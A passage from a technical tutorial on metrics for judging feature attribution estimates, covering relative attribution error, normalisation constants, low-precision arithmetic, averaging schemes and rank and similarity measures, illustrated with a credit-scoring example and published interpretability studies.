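and because 1 = cos² θ + sin² θ, this is the same as

RAE² = (s − cos θ)² + sin² θ

The first term depends on both the size and the pattern of the estimate. The second depends only on the pattern, so rescaling the estimate cannot remove it. Estimate B has the right size, so s = 1. Its cos θ is 21/25 = 0.84, an angle of about 33°. The formula gives 0.16² + 0.2944 = 0.32, and the square root is 0.566, as in the table.

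An attribution of all zeros has s = 0, and its RAE is 1 whatever the reference. Estimate E has perfect proportions but double the size, so s = 2 and θ = 0°, and its RAE is also 1. Yet the applicant can learn exactly which features mattered most from E and nothing from D. Tripling r gives an RAE of 2, the same as reversing every sign. RAE alone is therefore not enough for anyone who mainly wants to know the pattern.

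An estimate beats the all-zero attribution only if s is less than 2 cos θ. If the estimate is the right size (s = 1), its angle to the reference must be below 60°. An estimate of that size at 70° has an RAE of 1.15, even though it contains information about the reference and points closer to r than an unrelated attribution would. An unrelated attribution of the same size scores 1.41. Values a little above 1 are therefore hard to interpret without knowing s.

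RAE also favours estimates that are too small. For a fixed angle between 0° and 90°, the first term is zero when s = cos θ, which is less than 1. Shrinking B to 84% of its size lowers its RAE from 0.566 to 0.543, although its pattern is no better and its total falls from the correct 5 points to 4.2. The effect is stronger at 60°, where an estimate of the correct size scores 1 and one of half the size scores 0.87. The shrunken estimate is closer to the reference in straight-line distance, but a developer who tunes a method to minimise RAE will tend to get contributions that are too small. Completeness gives some protection because it fixes the total.

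Hydrologists had the same problem with models of river flow. In *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009) analysed a standard score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the observed flow. When the modelled and observed flows have the same average, the algebra is the same as for RAE, with correlation in place of cos θ and the ratio of modelled to observed standard deviation in place of s. For a given correlation, the score is highest when this ratio equals the correlation, so calibration favours models whose flows vary too little and which tend to underestimate flood peaks. Gupta and colleagues proposed measuring the correlation, the ratio of standard deviations and the ratio of average flows separately, then combining their distances from the ideal value of 1.

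For attributions, a simple remedy is to report s next to RAE. Readers can then compute the angle from cos θ = (1 + s² − RAE²) / (2s) and judge both pattern and size.

Dividing by the estimate instead of the reference does not solve the problem, although LAPACK's *How to Measure Errors*, from the 1999 user guide to a linear-algebra software library, notes that it is sometimes more convenient. In the credit example, it would improve E's score from 1 to 0.5 and leave D without a score. It also reverses the bias, because the best size for a given angle becomes 1/cos θ, so the measure favors estimates that are too large.

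### A few large features decide the score

The LAPACK guide illustrates vector error with the exact answer (1, 100, 9) and the approximation (1.1, 99, 11). The relative error is about 0.02 in the L2 and maximum norms and 0.03 in the L1 norm, and the guide describes the approximation as accurate to two decimal digits, but the first entry is 10% off and the third is 22% off. The overall error is small because the entry of 100, which is only 1% off, largely determines the denominator.

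The consequences can be worse for an attribution. Suppose income had contributed 40 points to the applicant's score instead of 4, and everything else stayed the same. An estimate that gets income right but reverses the other three signs has an RAE of 0.15, which is better than A or F scored in the original example. An applicant who relied on it would think that debt had helped and savings had hurt. The score is fair if the purpose of the explanation is to name income as the main factor. A lender who has to list several reasons for a refusal would need to check the smaller contributions separately, for instance by calculating the RAE without income, which gives 2 in this case.

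### Relative error in use: correcting attribution patching

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses relative error to evaluate a shortcut for studying language models. Its attributions score internal components, such as neurons, rather than input features, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

The reference comes from activation patching. The experimenter replaces one component's activation with its activation on a contrasting prompt, then recomputes the later layers. The component's effect is the resulting change in the logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one. Like leave-one-out, this takes one intervention per component. A single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons, and measuring all of them took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task.

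Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation, in about 0.3 seconds. It multiplies each component's change in activation by the slope of the output, so its estimates are inaccurate where the output curves. The correction method, GUIDED-AP, adds 256 exact measurements per layer. It uses 64 of them on a sample of components that ranges evenly from the smallest estimates to the largest. It uses the other 192 to replace the largest estimates with exact values. It then corrects the estimates for all unmeasured components by the median error in the sample. This works because, on a given prompt, many of the errors have the same sign.

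Zhang, Zheng and Wang calculate the L1 form for each layer and prompt and report the average. The table gives their results for 30 groups of prompts per task. "Checking only" uses about the same computing time to measure the largest estimates exactly and does not correct the rest.

| Task | Attribution patching | Checking only | GUIDED-AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out which person a sentence refers to | 1.474% | 1.292% | 0.952% |
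| Completing a fact | 1.828% | 1.725% | 1.230% |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 1.404% | 0.909% | 0.723% |

The correction removes between a third and a half of the original error. The gain over checking alone depends on the metric. For the first task, relative error falls by 26%, but mean absolute error, which does not divide by the reference, falls by only 16% on the same prompts. Relative error gives every prompt a similar weight, while mean absolute error gives more weight to prompts with large effects.

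All the percentages in the table are small, partly because the L1 form pools thousands of neurons. A total error of 1% may come from only a handful of them. In a smaller example with GPT-2, an older language model, four components accounted for 80% of the error.

#### The cost of reaching a target

Relative error also makes it possible to ask how much computation a given accuracy costs. On the full sets of 100 prompt groups per task, with a target of 1%, the answers differed sharply:

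| Task | GUIDED-AP: error | GUIDED-AP: seconds per layer | Checking only: measurements needed | Checking only: seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference to a person | 0.94% | 2.08 | 2,416 | 16.37 |
| Fact | 1.20% (misses the target) | 1.30 | 5,664 | 21.84 |
| Verb | 0.71% | 1.25 | 32 | 0.43 |

At a target error of 1%, GUIDED-AP is 7.9 times faster on the first task, misses the target on the second and is slower than simple checking on the third. These results depend heavily on the choice of target. At 2%, uncorrected attribution patching is already good enough on all three tasks, and at 0.5%, GUIDED-AP misses the target on all three with its budget of 256 measurements.

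#### Lower error with worse recall

Many users of these methods only want to find the most important components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang therefore also measured recall, the share of the ten components with the largest exact effects that an estimate places in its own top ten. In one experiment with attention heads in Qwen3-8B, a variant of GUIDED-AP lowered mean absolute error by 11%, but recall fell from 99.2% to 97.0%. The variant estimates the curvature of the output on earlier prompts and uses it to predict where the errors will be largest.

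A likely explanation is that the simple method measures the components with the largest estimates, which nearly guarantees that it finds the top ten. The variant moves some measurements to components with larger expected errors, many of them outside the top ten. This lowers its total error, but a few leading components are no longer measured exactly. The variant misses only slightly more of the top ten, about 0.3 components instead of 0.1, but the result shows that one measure can improve while the other gets worse. Estimate F is a smaller example, with a low RAE but the wrong order.

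Corrections can also increase the error itself. When the researchers used earlier prompts to correct each component's average effect, the error fell by 75% to 79% on factual completion but rose by 52% on one task with Qwen2.5. They prove that a correction improves an average only if it has the same sign as the error and is less than twice the error's size. This is the rule s < 2 cos θ for a single number, with the error as the reference and the correction as the estimate.

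#### A more precise reference

The reference patching effects are measured in 32-bit arithmetic, so they contain rounding errors. To see how much these errors mattered, Zhang, Zheng and Wang recalculated the last step of the reference in 64-bit precision and rescored the same estimates. GUIDED-AP's lead over checking only, in mean absolute error, shrank from 17.4% to 10.1% on the first task, from 26.2% to 23.4% on the second and from 19.9% to 15.4% on the third. Its speed advantage at the 1% target fell from 7.9 times to 6.7 times. The largest relative drop was on the verb task with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, where the lead fell from 10.9% to 4.1%.

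Under the original scoring, any component a method had measured counted as error-free, because the measurement and the reference shared the same rounding. The new, higher-precision reference did not share it, so the rounding counted as error. When the researchers also took GUIDED-AP's measurements in the higher precision, its leads on Gemma recovered to 16.3%, 25.4% and 20.4%. The correction therefore holds up, but because total errors were near 1%, rounding in the reference changed the apparent gain by several percentage points.

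## Normalisation constants, near-zero references and averaging

Relative attribution error divides by the size of the reference, so it becomes unstable when that size is close to zero. The constant ε in the denominator guards against this. Writing the formula as a product shows how:

‖e − r‖₂ / (‖r‖₂ + ε) = [‖e − r‖₂ / ‖r‖₂] × [‖r‖₂ / (‖r‖₂ + ε)]

The first factor is the relative error without any constant, and the second scales it down. The second factor is close to 1 when the reference is much larger than ε, ½ when it equals ε, and close to 0 when it is much smaller.

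In the credit example, r has a norm of 5 points and estimate A lies 1 point away from it. Suppose another applicant's reference has a norm of 0.005 points and the estimate lies 0.05 points away.

| ε | Estimate A | Applicant with the tiny reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 0.200 | 10.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.200 | 8.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.200 | 3.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.196 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.05 |

A's score hardly changes between the first row and the fourth, while the other applicant's falls by a factor of 21. The score of 10 is accurate because the error is ten times the reference, but an error of 0.05 points would not matter to any applicant.

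The score of 0.48 is misleading for a different reason. Without a constant, an all-zero attribution has an RAE of 1, so 0.48 looks clearly better than no explanation. But a large ε also lowers the all-zero attribution's score. With ε = 0.1, that score is 0.005/0.105 = 0.048 for this applicant, and the estimate's score is ten times worse.

A tiny ε is useful only when the reference is exactly zero. If the estimate is also zero, ε turns 0/0 into 0, which is correct. If the estimate has a norm of 0.05, setting ε = 10⁻¹² gives a score of 50 billion, which keeps the program running but is meaningless.

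The same constant can also produce a plausible wrong answer. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) converts Shapley values into shares ten times per second of driving, dividing each absolute value by the sum of the absolute values plus 10⁻¹². It then calculates the entropy H of the shares and an "effective number of contributing cues", 2^H. If every Shapley value is zero at some moment, all the shares are zero and H is zero, so 2^H gives one contributing cue when there are none.

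### When a reference is close to zero

Some references should be close to zero. An applicant who resembles the baseline in every respect gets almost the baseline score, and no feature contributes much. Any large contributions in an estimate for this applicant are errors, and the absolute error measures their size.

The reference can be large even when the difference between the two scores is small, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. For example, the contributions (4, −3, −2, 1) add up to zero, so the applicant gets exactly the baseline score, but the norm is still 5.48 and RAE works normally. The norm of r, rather than the score difference, therefore shows whether the reference is too small.

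The L2 norm can also be small when the score difference is large. If 10,000 pixels contribute equally to a score difference of 5, each contributes 0.0005. The L1 norm is then 5, but the L2 norm is only 0.05, and a constant of 0.1 would cut the RAE to a third of its value without the constant. In general, completeness guarantees only that the L2 norm is at least the score difference divided by √d.

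Leave-one-out does not satisfy completeness, so its values can all be zero even when the score is far from the baseline, for example when an otherwise neutral review contains two redundant words.

#### How a small denominator amplifies error

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, prove a bound that quantifies the danger. They attribute a language model's behaviour to its attention heads rather than to input features. They vary how often two symbols occur in a prompt and measure the resulting change, Δ, in the model's preference between two answer words. They then disable a set of heads, or replace the heads' outputs with averages from the other kind of prompt, and score the set by the fraction of Δ it accounts for.

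The heads' attributions predict that score. If the effects of these interventions differ from the attributions by at most m, the score differs from the prediction by at most m/|Δ|. In the main experiment, Δ was 0.239 for one ordering of the symbols and between 1.66 and 3.18 for the other three. A mismatch of 0.05 could therefore shift the score by up to 0.21 for the first ordering but by no more than 0.03 for the others. In the paper's words, "Weak contrasts amplify normalized error". However, m/|Δ| is only an upper bound, and the ordering with the weakest contrast in fact produced some of the best scores, with a single head accounting for more than 90% of the effect.

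Similarly, moving an estimate by a distance m changes its RAE by at most m/‖r‖. Sampling noise of 0.01 can shift the score by 0.002 when ‖r‖ is 5, and by 2 when ‖r‖ is 0.005. Unlike a score that divides by the difference in the model's output, RAE divides by the norm of the reference, so it is not inflated for the applicant whose contributions cancel.

### Sixteen-bit arithmetic

Neural networks often run in 16-bit arithmetic to save memory and time, and the constant 10⁻¹² does not survive in every 16-bit format.

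| Format | Smallest positive number | What 10⁻¹² becomes |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE half precision (16 bits) | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | about 10⁻¹² |
| IEEE single precision (32 bits) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | about 10⁻¹² |

In half precision, the constant rounds to zero and no longer prevents division by zero. A zero reference then gives infinity, or "not a number" if the estimate is also zero. One such result makes the average over a whole test set infinite or "not a number".

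The bfloat16 format avoids this because it has as many exponent bits as single precision, and so nearly the same range. However, its steps are coarser. Rounding to bfloat16 can change an entry by up to about 0.4%, so an RAE below 1% may consist largely of rounding error.

A larger constant only partly solves the problem in half precision. The value 10⁻⁷ does not round to zero, but 0.05/10⁻⁷ is 500,000, which exceeds the format's largest finite value of 65,504, so the result is still infinity.

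The computed norm of a nonzero reference can also be zero. Suppose a reference has 10,000 pixels, each with an attribution of 0.0001, which half precision can represent. Its true L2 norm is 0.01, but software that squares the entries in half precision rounds each square, 10⁻⁸, to zero and so computes a norm of zero.

The remedy is to convert both attributions to 32 bits before subtracting or squaring. Conversion cannot restore entries that have already become zero, so it is safer to compute the attributions in 32 bits from the start. At this precision, adding 10⁻¹² to a norm above about 3 × 10⁻⁵ has no effect, because the sum rounds back to the original number. This is harmless, since dividing by a norm of that size is safe without the constant.

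### Units

A fixed ε makes the RAE depend on the units of the lender's scores, which dividing by the reference is meant to prevent. With ε = 0.1, the applicant with the tiny reference has an RAE of 0.48. If the lender keeps the same model and estimate but expresses its scores in tenths of a point, the reference norm becomes 0.05, the error becomes 0.5, and the RAE becomes 0.5/0.15 = 3.33.

The choice between logits and probabilities has the same effect. In the earlier example of two features that add 6 and 3 to a logit, the Shapley values have a norm of 6.71 for the logit and 0.35 for the probability. An estimate that is 20% too large for every feature should score 0.2 in both cases, but with ε = 0.1 it scores 0.197 for the logit and 0.156 for the probability. Leave-one-out attributions for the probability have a norm of only 0.047, so the same 20% error scores 0.064.

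Rescaling the inputs changes some attributions but not others. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and the model and baseline change to match. Every slope becomes 255 times smaller. Integrated Gradients stays the same because it multiplies the slopes by pixel differences that are 255 times larger. An attribution that is just the local slope shrinks. If its norm was 1, it is now 0.004, and a constant of 0.01 lowers the score by 72% instead of 1%.

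A value of ε is therefore hard to judge without knowing the unit of the score and the typical size of the references. Zhang and colleagues use 10⁻¹², which is so small that the choice of unit doesn't matter, but it also doesn't prevent very large relative errors when a reference is tiny but not zero.

### Remedies from forecasting

Forecasters face the same problem with percentage errors. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives an example from bicycle hire in Seoul, where the forecasts were off by about 14 bicycles. That error is 1.4% when people hire 1,000 bicycles an hour and 700% when they hire two, so the hours with few hires dominate the average percentage. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) reviews the many formulas devised in response, most of which can also be used for attributions.

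#### A floor for the denominator

The denominator can be the larger of ‖r‖ and a fixed floor. Unlike an added constant, a floor does not change the score of any input whose reference norm is above it. If the floor is 1% of the median reference norm in the test set and that median is 5, the floor is 0.05 and the tiny case scores 1. Such a floor also scales with the units of the attributions, so the score does not depend on the choice of units.

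One drawback is that when the reference is below the floor, the score is effectively an absolute error. Another is that the floor depends on the test set, so two studies of the same method can get different scores for the same input. A universal floor would be worse. The forecasting review points out that a threshold of 0.5 cannot suit both a series that reaches 1,000 and one that stays between 0 and 1. It describes such formulas as ad hoc, because their averages no longer estimate the mean or median of anything in particular.

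When the reference comes from sampling, measurement noise gives a less arbitrary floor. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) measures this noise by running each attribution method twice on every data point, with 200 random feature orders each time, and taking the mean absolute difference between the two runs. This was to check whether sampling noise explained why the paper's own method, DAG-SHAP, came closest to the benchmark. DAG-SHAP was still the closest on every dataset and model after an adjustment for the noise.

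The same procedure can set a floor for RAE. If two independent runs of the reference lie a distance D apart, the noise in each is about D/√2. Suppose two runs for the applicant with the tiny reference differ by 0.007 points. The noise in each run is then about 0.005, as large as the reference. Another run could easily have had a norm of 0.002 or 0.01, which would have made the RAE about 25 or 5 instead of 10. The absolute error of 0.05 is well above the noise and remains informative. This floor requires a second run of the reference, which is often the calculation that takes the most compute in the study, and it does not account for any bias that both runs share.

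#### Absolute error beside relative error

Reporting both absolute and relative error needs no constant and discards nothing. *QuadraSHAP* reports both for text classifiers. Its main measure is the largest absolute error among a text's features, and it also gives the median size of the largest attribution in a text, which is 0.19 to 0.95 depending on the dataset. KernelSHAP's error is 10% to 43% of that size, and its relative L2 error is 0.18 to 0.49. For a simpler sampling method, the figures are 16% to 84% and 0.29 to 0.94. Both methods have substantial errors on both measures, so small denominators do not explain the errors.

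The drawback is that two measures can rank methods differently, and readers then have to decide which one matters for their purpose.

#### Leaving inputs out

Some forecasting software skips periods in which the true value is zero. The review objects that this treats accuracy in those periods as unimportant, which may or may not be right. For attributions, that assumption is often wrong, because an input with a near-zero reference is a good test of whether a method reports spurious contributions, and leaving it out hides that fault.

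Exclusion is more defensible if researchers fix the rule in advance and report how many inputs it removed and their absolute errors. Researchers can also filter inputs before scoring. Zhang and colleagues keep only images that the classifier labels correctly and with a confidence above 0.6 in some experiments and 0.8 in others. This probably removes many inputs with small references, but the results then apply only to confident, correct predictions, and people often want explanations for uncertain or incorrect ones.

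#### Symmetric denominators

A symmetric version divides by the average size of the two attributions:

2‖e − r‖ / (‖e‖ + ‖r‖)

This metric cannot exceed 2, which limits how much a single input can change an average. RAE rates the all-zero estimate D and the doubled estimate E equally, but this metric gives them scores of 2 and 0.67.

The symmetric error favours attributions that are too large: an estimate that is 50% too small scores 0.67, while one that is 50% too large scores 0.4. When the reference is exactly zero, every non-zero estimate scores 2, whether its norm is 0.0001 or 100. When both are zero, the formula is undefined and still needs a constant. The forecasting review finds the same faults in the symmetric percentage error, which many early forecasting competitions used. A version that takes the arctangent of the ratio keeps the score below π/2 but has the same problems when the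 reference is zero.

#### A common yardstick

The last option is to divide every error by the same number, regardless of the individual reference. Forecasters often use the average error of a naive forecast, such as repeating the previous value, and call the result the mean absolute scaled error. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) applies this measure to attributions that divide a change in a business figure among its causes. In a simulation with a linear formula and known contributions, the error fell towards zero as the sample grew.

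Feature attributions have no previous value to repeat, so a natural choice of naive method is the all-zero attribution. Its average error is the average norm of the references, so the score becomes the average error divided by the average reference norm. The drawback is that inputs with small references then have little influence on the result.

### Averaging over many inputs

A study usually reports one number for a whole test set, and the way it averages can matter more than the choice of ε. Suppose that a test set contains 99 inputs with ‖r‖ = 5 and an RAE of 0.05, plus the applicant with the tiny reference and an RAE of 10. Leaving out ε, there are three common summaries:

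- The mean of ratios is (99 × 0.05 + 10)/100 = 0.15.
- The median of the ratios is 0.05.
- The ratio of sums, which is the total error divided by the total size of the references, is 24.8/495.005 = 0.05.

One input in a hundred accounts for two thirds of the mean of ratios, even though its absolute error is the smallest, at 0.05 points against 0.25 for each of the others. With ε = 0.1, this mean would fall to 0.053.

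The mean of ratios measures the average relative error, with every input counted equally. This is the right measure when each input is a person who will receive an explanation, but it is only as reliable as the smallest references. The averages for GUIDED-AP in the previous section are means of ratios. The median describes a typical input and ignores how large the errors are in the worse half, so it should appear with the worst case or a high percentile. The ratio of sums is the share of all the credit in the test set that is in error, and it weights each input in proportion to the size of its reference.

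A geometric mean also reduces the influence of large ratios, and here it gives 0.053. According to the forecasting review, though, one perfect result makes a geometric mean zero, however bad the others are. A study that only compares two methods can avoid denominators by counting the inputs on which each has the smaller error, but a method that wins narrowly on 99 of 100 inputs and fails badly on the other would come out ahead.

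Papers do not always make clear which summary they use, but readers can sometimes infer it from the reported numbers. Zhang and colleagues report how far their attributions are from satisfying completeness, both as an absolute error and as a percentage. With 10 steps along the path, the errors are 1.483 and 19.30%, and with 100 steps they are 0.229 and 2.98%. In both cases, the absolute error divided by the percentage is about 7.7. This constant denominator suggests a ratio of averages, because a mean of ratios would be unlikely to stay so nearly proportional to the absolute error.

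#### A case where the order of averaging mattered

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found a large effect of this kind in research on circuits. A circuit is a small part of a language model that supposedly performs a particular task, in this case completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. Researchers had tested a proposed circuit in GPT-2 by replacing the activity of everything outside it with averages and measuring how much of the model's preference for the right name remained.

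The original researchers averaged this preference over all the prompts before taking the percentage, which came to 87%. Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, and got a substantially higher result. A few prompts had values in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model had almost no preference between the two names, so the denominator was close to zero.

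The ratio of averages was not necessarily the better measure. The percentages varied widely between prompts, and 150% on one prompt and 50% on another can average to 100%. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average. RAE is less prone to this problem because a norm cannot be negative, so errors on different inputs cannot cancel.

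#### When large references dominate

A ratio of sums can be low even when the attribution method fails on most of a test set. Suppose 90 inputs have references of norm 0.5 and estimates of zero, while 10 inputs have references of norm 50 and errors of 1. The median RAE is 1 and the mean is 0.90, but the ratio of sums is 0.10.

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, ran into this problem when they trained neural networks to predict attributions. To save computation, they trained on noisy estimates instead of exact values. They tested this on photographs divided into 196 patches, with reference values for 100 images, each estimated from a million samples. The method worked well for Shapley values. A network trained on 512-sample estimates was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000 samples.

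They also tried two related kinds of attribution. The Banzhaf value resembles the Shapley value but gives every subset of features the same weight. LIME fits a linear model to the scores of randomly chosen subsets. For both, the networks had a lower squared error than the noisy estimates they were trained on, but ranked the patches within an image less accurately.

The cause was that most images had very small Banzhaf and LIME values, and a few had much larger ones. Squared error depends mainly on those few, so a network can get a low error by predicting them well and predicting roughly zero for the rest. Covert and colleagues trace the small values to the subsets these methods rely on, most of which contain about half the patches. Half of a large object is often enough for the classifier to be certain, so adding one more patch changes nothing. Completeness keeps Shapley values from shrinking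 in this way.

To address this, Covert and colleagues rescaled each set of training values to a norm of 1. For Banzhaf values, the networks then ranked the patches better than the noisy estimates did, but had a higher squared error. For LIME, the gain was modest and appeared mainly when the estimates were very noisy.

Rescaling also introduces a bias, because the exact norm is unknown and we have to divide by the noisy one. Suppose the exact attribution is (1, 0) and noise adds +1 or −1 to the second entry with equal probability. The noisy attributions average to (1, 0), but after rescaling they are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which average to (0.71, 0). The bias grows as the exact attribution gets smaller, and if the exact attribution is zero, rescaling turns pure noise into a vector of norm 1.

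## Metrics that ignore size: cosine, correlation, rank and image similarity

Relative attribution error gives the doubled estimate E the same score as an attribution of all zeros, even though E would be enough for someone who only wants to know which features mattered most. Other metrics compare only the proportions, the order or the signs of two attributions. The table shows their scores for the six estimates from the credit example, where r = (4, −2, 2, 1).

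| Estimate | RAE | Cosine | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Top-1 overlap | Top-3 overlap | Sign agreement | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (20% too large) | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| B (two values swapped) | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| C (signs reversed) | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D (all zero) | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
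| E (doubled) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| F (0.6 points moved) | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.98 |

A dash means the metric is undefined. The rank correlations (Spearman and Kendall) use signed values, while top-k overlap uses absolute values. The SSIM column treats the four values as one small image patch and omits the two constants in the SSIM formula.

F scores better than A on RAE, but A scores better on cosine, Pearson, Spearman and Kendall. A is more useful to an applicant who wants to know which reasons came first, because F swaps the order of two of them, while F is more useful to one who wants to know how many points the debt took off.

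### Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle θ between the two attributions:

cos θ = Σ eᵢrᵢ / (‖e‖₂ ‖r‖₂)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two attributions have the same proportions and −1 when they have the same proportions but every sign is reversed. Multiplying either attribution by a positive number leaves it unchanged. If both attributions are scaled to a norm of 1, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 cos θ), where cos θ is their cosine similarity. This distance is also the RAE after scaling, so each can be calculated from the other.

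An estimate with a cosine near 1 can still have a sizable RAE. When the cosine is 0.98, sin θ is about 0.2, so no rescaling of the estimate can bring its RAE below about 20%. Features with large attributions also dominate the cosine, as they dominate RAE. In the earlier variant where income contributed 40 points, the estimate that got income right but reversed the signs of the other three features has a cosine of 0.99.

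Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of the two attributions after subtracting each one's own mean. It therefore also ignores a constant shift, which is a serious drawback because zero has a meaning in an attribution. Adding 3 points to every feature turns r into (7, 1, 5, 4). Debt now seems to help the applicant, and the total rises from 5 to 17, but the Pearson correlation with r is still 1, while the cosine falls to 0.84. In an image map where most pixels are close to zero, the mean is usually small and the two metrics are nearly equal.

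Pearson correlation is also unstable when an attribution's values barely vary, as *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) shows. Suppose four features contribute 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00, and an estimate gives 1.00, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.00. No value is off by more than 0.02 and the RAE is 0.014, but the Pearson correlation is −1. For the product of three features whose Shapley values were (8, 8, 8), the Pearson correlation is undefined (0/0) even for a perfect estimate.

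### Rank correlation

Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank and then takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties, this simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (d(d² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks and d is the number of features. Kendall's correlation, τ, looks at every pair of features. It is the number of pairs that both attributions put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs. This makes it easy to interpret, since, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes, the share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2. For B and F, τ is 0.67, so one pair in six is wrong.

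Both correlations stay the same under any change that preserves the order of the features, even if it shifts or stretches some features more than others. They also give B and F the same score, although only B puts the wrong feature first.

Kendall's τ needs a rule for tied pairs. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021), a tied pair counts as neither right nor wrong but stays in the total. Taking the absolute values of r creates a tie between debt (−2) and years in the job (2). Comparing these absolute values with themselves then gives five agreeing pairs out of six, so a perfect match scores only 0.83. The variant tau-b corrects the denominator for ties and gives 1. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) uses tau-b to look for duplicates among 14 evaluation metrics. It treats two metrics as possibly redundant only if τ exceeds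 0.9, which, without ties, means they order more than 95% of pairs the same way.

Near-ties are harder to handle because a tiny error can reverse their order. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks the regions of each image and combines the ranks across a dataset. The Pearson correlation of the combined ranks was slightly more stable than Spearman's, which would rank them a second time.

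#### Long tails of unimportant features

Near-ties become a serious problem when most features contribute almost nothing. In an image of 10,000 pixels where 100 matter, 98% of pairs consist of two unimportant pixels. An estimate could rank the 100 important pixels above all the others and in the right order, and still have a Kendall correlation of about 0.02 if it orders the rest at random.

In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) compare two attributions for the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". The first gives the first six words 0.01 to 0.06 in rising order and "great" 1.00. The second gives the six words the same values in falling order and "great" 0.80. Both identify "great" as the most important word, but their Kendall correlation is −0.43. Their Pearson correlation is 0.99, and Jukić et al. recommend Pearson over Kendall.

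To support this, Jukić and colleagues measured the agreement between several attribution methods on four text datasets. Pearson correlations were higher than Kendall correlations in almost every comparison. They take this as a sign that Kendall's metric penalizes trivial differences, but Kendall's τ is normally smaller than the Pearson correlation. For two normally distributed variables, it equals (2/π) × arcsin of the Pearson correlation. The table applies that formula to their results for DeepLIFT and Grad-SHAP on a recurrent network.

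| Dataset | Pearson | Kendall | Kendall expected from Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ (subjective or objective film text) | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| SST (short film reviews) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| TREC (types of question) | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

On the first two datasets, the different scales of the two metrics account for the whole gap. On the other two, Kendall is lower than expected. This fits the explanation of Jukić and colleagues, especially for the long reviews, where many words probably have little effect. The last column is only a rough guide because attributions are not normally distributed. A higher agreement score also isn't evidence of a better metric. For example, the Pearson correlation of 0.99 in the Rashomon example depends almost entirely on one word.

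#### When rank and size disagree

Alkhatib and colleagues report cosine similarity, Spearman correlation and R² for ViaSHAP, a model that estimates Shapley values and adds them up to make its prediction. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the squared spread of the reference around its mean, so it is sensitive to size. It is 1 for a perfect estimate and negative for one that does worse than giving every feature the reference's average attribution. The three rows are averages over test inputs for differently trained versions of the model.

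| Dataset and rule for absent features | Cosine | Spearman | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fars, fixed baseline | 0.995 | 0.724 | 0.988 |
| Mozilla4, interventional | 0.884 | 0.909 | 0.124 |
| Phonemes, interventional | 0.347 | 0.845 | −8.204 |

The Fars result is what we would expect if the estimate gets a few large contributions right but puts many small ones in the wrong order. On Phonemes, the order is mostly right but the sizes are badly wrong. The R² averages are unreliable, with a standard deviation between inputs of 1.6 for Mozilla4 and 14 for Phonemes, so a minority of inputs may be lowering them a lot.

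The choice of metric also affected the comparison of four ViaSHAP designs on 25 datasets. An ordinary neural network with enlarged layers ranked first by cosine similarity, but the differences between the designs were not statistically significant. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns the functions on its connections, ranked first by Spearman correlation, and the smaller ordinary network was significantly worse than the other three designs.

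### Top-k overlap and sign agreement

Top-k overlap ignores the tail by comparing only the k features with the largest absolute values. It is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) calls it feature agreement and adds three stricter versions, based on what practitioners regard as disagreement. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses the same metrics in its work on training models whose explanations agree.

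The result can depend heavily on k. With k = 1, F scores 1 and B scores 0, because B puts years in the job above income. With k = 3, B scores 1 and F scores 0.67, because F replaces years in the job with savings. With k = 4, every estimate that ranks the features scores 1. With k = 2, the score is ambiguous because debt and years in the job tie for second place in r. F scores 1 if the software picks debt and 0.5 if it picks years in the job.

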